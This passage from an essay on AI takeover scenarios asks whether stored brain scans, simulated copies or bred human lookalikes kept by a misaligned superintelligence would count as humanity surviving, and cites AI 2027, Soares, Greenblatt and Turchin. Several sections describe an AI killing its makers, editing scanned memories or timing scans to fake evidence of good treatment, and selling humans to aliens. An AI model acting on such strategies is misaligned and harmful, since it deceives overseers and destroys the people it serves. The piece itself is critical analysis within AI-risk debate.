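In the same ending of *AI 2027*, bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" live on Earth by 2035. They sit in something like offices all day, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of it. Consensus-1 keeps them because they satisfy some of the drives it inherited from the AIs that designed it.

The creatures in this case can certainly feel, assuming that a living brain much like ours is enough for that, and they may well be happy. But none of them is anyone who died in 2030, and they could not have agreed to being made that way. An observer who asked what happened to the AI's makers would learn that the AI had killed them and bred pets that resembled them.

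Soares expects something of this kind from an AI that cares about humans a little, and he doesn't count such a facsimile as sparing people. He thinks the AI's weak preference would probably become distorted, so that existing people wouldn't be the best way to satisfy it. A participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* explained how this could happen. A less intelligent AI with a preference about humans may satisfy it by keeping people alive and well. A superintelligence would be much better at finding whatever satisfied the preference most, which is unlikely to be people who are alive and well. For instance, if the AI wanted human approval, the creatures in the offices would give it more than humans ever did.

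Such creatures are less useful to an AI that wants to show how it treated its makers. If they clearly aren't its makers, they wouldn't be evidence of that, so the AI would have to keep real humans or pass the replacements off as its makers' descendants.

Greenblatt doesn't count such newly made beings as survivors, so by his definition a planet of perfect human lookalikes might not be surviving humanity. He also doesn't call it extinction if people knowingly choose to turn themselves into something very inhuman, so a population of tentacled beings could qualify if people had freely decided to become them.

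Humans grown from stored genomes would be human in every biological sense, but they wouldn't be the people whose genomes the AI had used, any more than one identical twin is the other. An observer who cared about the species would prefer them to simulated copies of the dead, but one who cared about the people who had lived, and thought a copy could be the same person, would prefer the copies.

The table shows how the verdict depends on what the observer believes.

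| What the observer believes | Scans never run | Simulated copies of the dead | New human-like beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is a living body | Everyone died | Everyone died, though the copies may deserve good treatment | Everyone died |
| A person survives through memory and character, and simulated minds are conscious | Everyone is dead unless somebody runs the scans | Everyone with a copy survived, but several copies of one person cause trouble | Everyone died |
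| Identity isn't what matters (Parfit), and simulated minds are conscious | What matters is lost unless somebody runs the scans | Nearly everything that matters survived, however many copies there are | Nearly everything that matters is lost |
| Simulated minds feel nothing | Everyone died, though the data might help to rebuild living brains | Nobody is there | Living creatures may feel, but the humans died |
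| Only the species matters | Extinct, unless the AI also kept genomes and uses them | Probably extinct | It depends how human they are |

An AI that doesn't know which row its observers belong in can't be sure that stored brain data or simulated people will be enough. Living people from before the takeover, and their descendants, would satisfy observers in all five rows that humanity survived.

Turchin worries that a young AI might take some philosophers' ideas too literally, including the claims that consciousness is an illusion and that personal identity is an illusion. The second claim could lead it to think that killing people and replacing them is acceptable. Parfit meant his conclusion about personal identity to be consoling, but an AI could use it as an excuse for such killing.

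### Waking the witnesses

Stored scans do have one advantage over a living population, since they preserve firsthand memories. People in a habitat a million years from now would know only what their ancestors or the AI had told them about the takeover, but an observer could run a scan from 2030 and ask that person what happened.

With eight billion scans, the observer could pick witnesses at random and see whether their accounts agreed. It could also restart a witness from the same stored state and ask the questions in a different order. If the observer ran the scans on its own computers, the AI couldn't listen in or threaten anyone. But the AI would have had the files for a very long time beforehand, and a copy with edited memories would sincerely give false evidence, so the observer could rely on the testimony only as far as it had reason to trust the copies.

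Even an untouched scan contains no record of what happened after the AI made it, so it can't show whether the AI has since run other copies of the same person, mistreated them and deleted them.

An honest archive of brain scans would be evidence against Consensus-1. If the last hours of memory survived, anyone scanned after the attack would remember people dying all around them. Consensus-1 could instead scan people secretly a week before the attack, so that the copies remembered nothing wrong, but an observer might wonder why eight billion people's memories all stopped in the same week. An AI that planned to use its archive as proof of good treatment would do better to ask permission and avoid killing anyone who refused.

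The interview is also a moral problem if simulated people can suffer. The observer would wake a dead woman among aliens, tell her what had happened to everyone she knew, and then decide whether to switch her off. A careless observer could be as dangerous to her as the AI was. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions the worry that someone who doesn't have your best interests in mind might control the system your mind runs on, and notes that this may be more alarming to people who think the copy would really be them.

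Turchin has tried to give misaligned AIs a reason to revive him. He claims to know a secret that would benefit most of them, and says an AI can learn it only by scanning his brain, running the copy and asking. He adds that he will be able to provide it only if he is alive in a world that a benevolent AI has created. But an AI that can run his copy could presumably also search it for the secret without becoming benevolent.

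### Selling the archive

Turchin and Soares both allow that an AI might sell its data on humans to aliens, and it might meet a buyer before it met anyone who would judge how it treated its creators. Until then, it would store the brain scans whether it meant to sell them or to present them as proof, but its reasons for looking after them would differ.

An AI that plans to sell its scans of humans has a reason to keep them complete and accurate, because a buyer wants the humans themselves. If the scans are meant for an observer who wants to learn about the AI, it has a reason to keep whatever makes the best impression. People in the archive would also be more likely to wake up after a sale, since a buyer would be unlikely to pay for eight billion minds and leave them in storage. Their lives after waking would depend on the buyer. Turchin hopes for a benevolent AI, but he also lists less appealing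 uses for uploads, such as working as components inside an AI or as the brains of robots.

The AI could sell the same data to any number of buyers and still have it. Replying to people who raised the possibility of a sale, Soares asked whether someone has died if the AI sells several copies of her, if she doesn't wake up until billions of years later in an alien zoo, or if the aliens distort her mind before restoring it. He thought the ordinary concept of death "gets dodgy" in such cases, and treated the subject as a tangent. He also doubted that a sale was as likely as some people seemed to think, because it is a fairly specific outcome. After a long argument with Matolcsi over simulations, however, he wrote that this sort of hope essentially comes down to the possibility that the AI sells humans to aliens.

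If the AI sold the humans it had kept, they could lose their value as proof of good treatment, because a civilisation that might one day be at the AI's mercy would learn that it treats weaker parties as merchandise. That civilisation might think better of the AI if the buyer had paid to set the people free, but the payment would still reward the AI for having humans and not for treating them well. If buyers paid as much for a scan as for a living person, the AI would gain no reason from these sales to keep anyone's body alive.

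### Is "everyone dies" a fair description?

Soares and Yudkowsky warn that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Some of their critics think this warning is misleading if the AI is likely to keep or sell people's brain scans, because those people might live again.

Someone replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. They added that if it is false that people will almost certainly be killed, saying so to frighten them is deceptive, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill all of humanity. Soares answered that he saw no plausible way for humanity to continue without going through something he would squarely call death. He allowed that aliens might restore people afterwards, or that someone might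 rescue them in a simulation, but he didn't think he had to mention this every time. He pointed out that most people say they believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers.

The same disagreement came up in another forum discussion. One participant thought most reasonable people would consider "some humans may survive as brain scans, and the AI may do cruel things to them" as bad as everyone being killed, or worse. Others objected that this wasn't the outcome in dispute. One of them described Greenblatt's view as closer to humans getting a solar system or two and having decent lives. Greenblatt confirmed this, but stressed that he also thought terrible violence was reasonably likely. Another participant said that people who say an AI "may not literally kill everyone" can mean either outcome, and that the average person would be much more alarmed by a hard drive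 full of brain states than by life on Earth under AI surveillance.

"Everyone dies" seems a fair description if all that remains is an archive that nobody runs, or the creatures in the offices. It is doubtful if people agreed to uploading and are living as simulations, and wrong if a population is still alive on Earth. *AI 2027* includes a joking note about this difficulty after the robots scan the victims: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably."

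One forum participant showed how easily counting copies elsewhere as survival leads to unreasonable conclusions. He could promise that, if humans ever build a friendly AI, he would use part of his share of the universe to simulate many early Earths where everyone survives. By that reasoning, nobody could ever say that AI will kill people, because most of the people hearing the warning would be in one of his simulations.

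Some participants also doubted that an AI would stop at scans. One argued that for an AI that can reach billions of galaxies, the extra resources needed to keep people physically alive are negligible, so any preference strong enough to make it save scans should also make it keep people alive, especially since people strongly prefer that. This is a good argument about an AI that cares slightly about humans, but it doesn't apply to one that keeps them for display, which would keep them physically alive only if it thought some observer wouldn't accept scans as proof.
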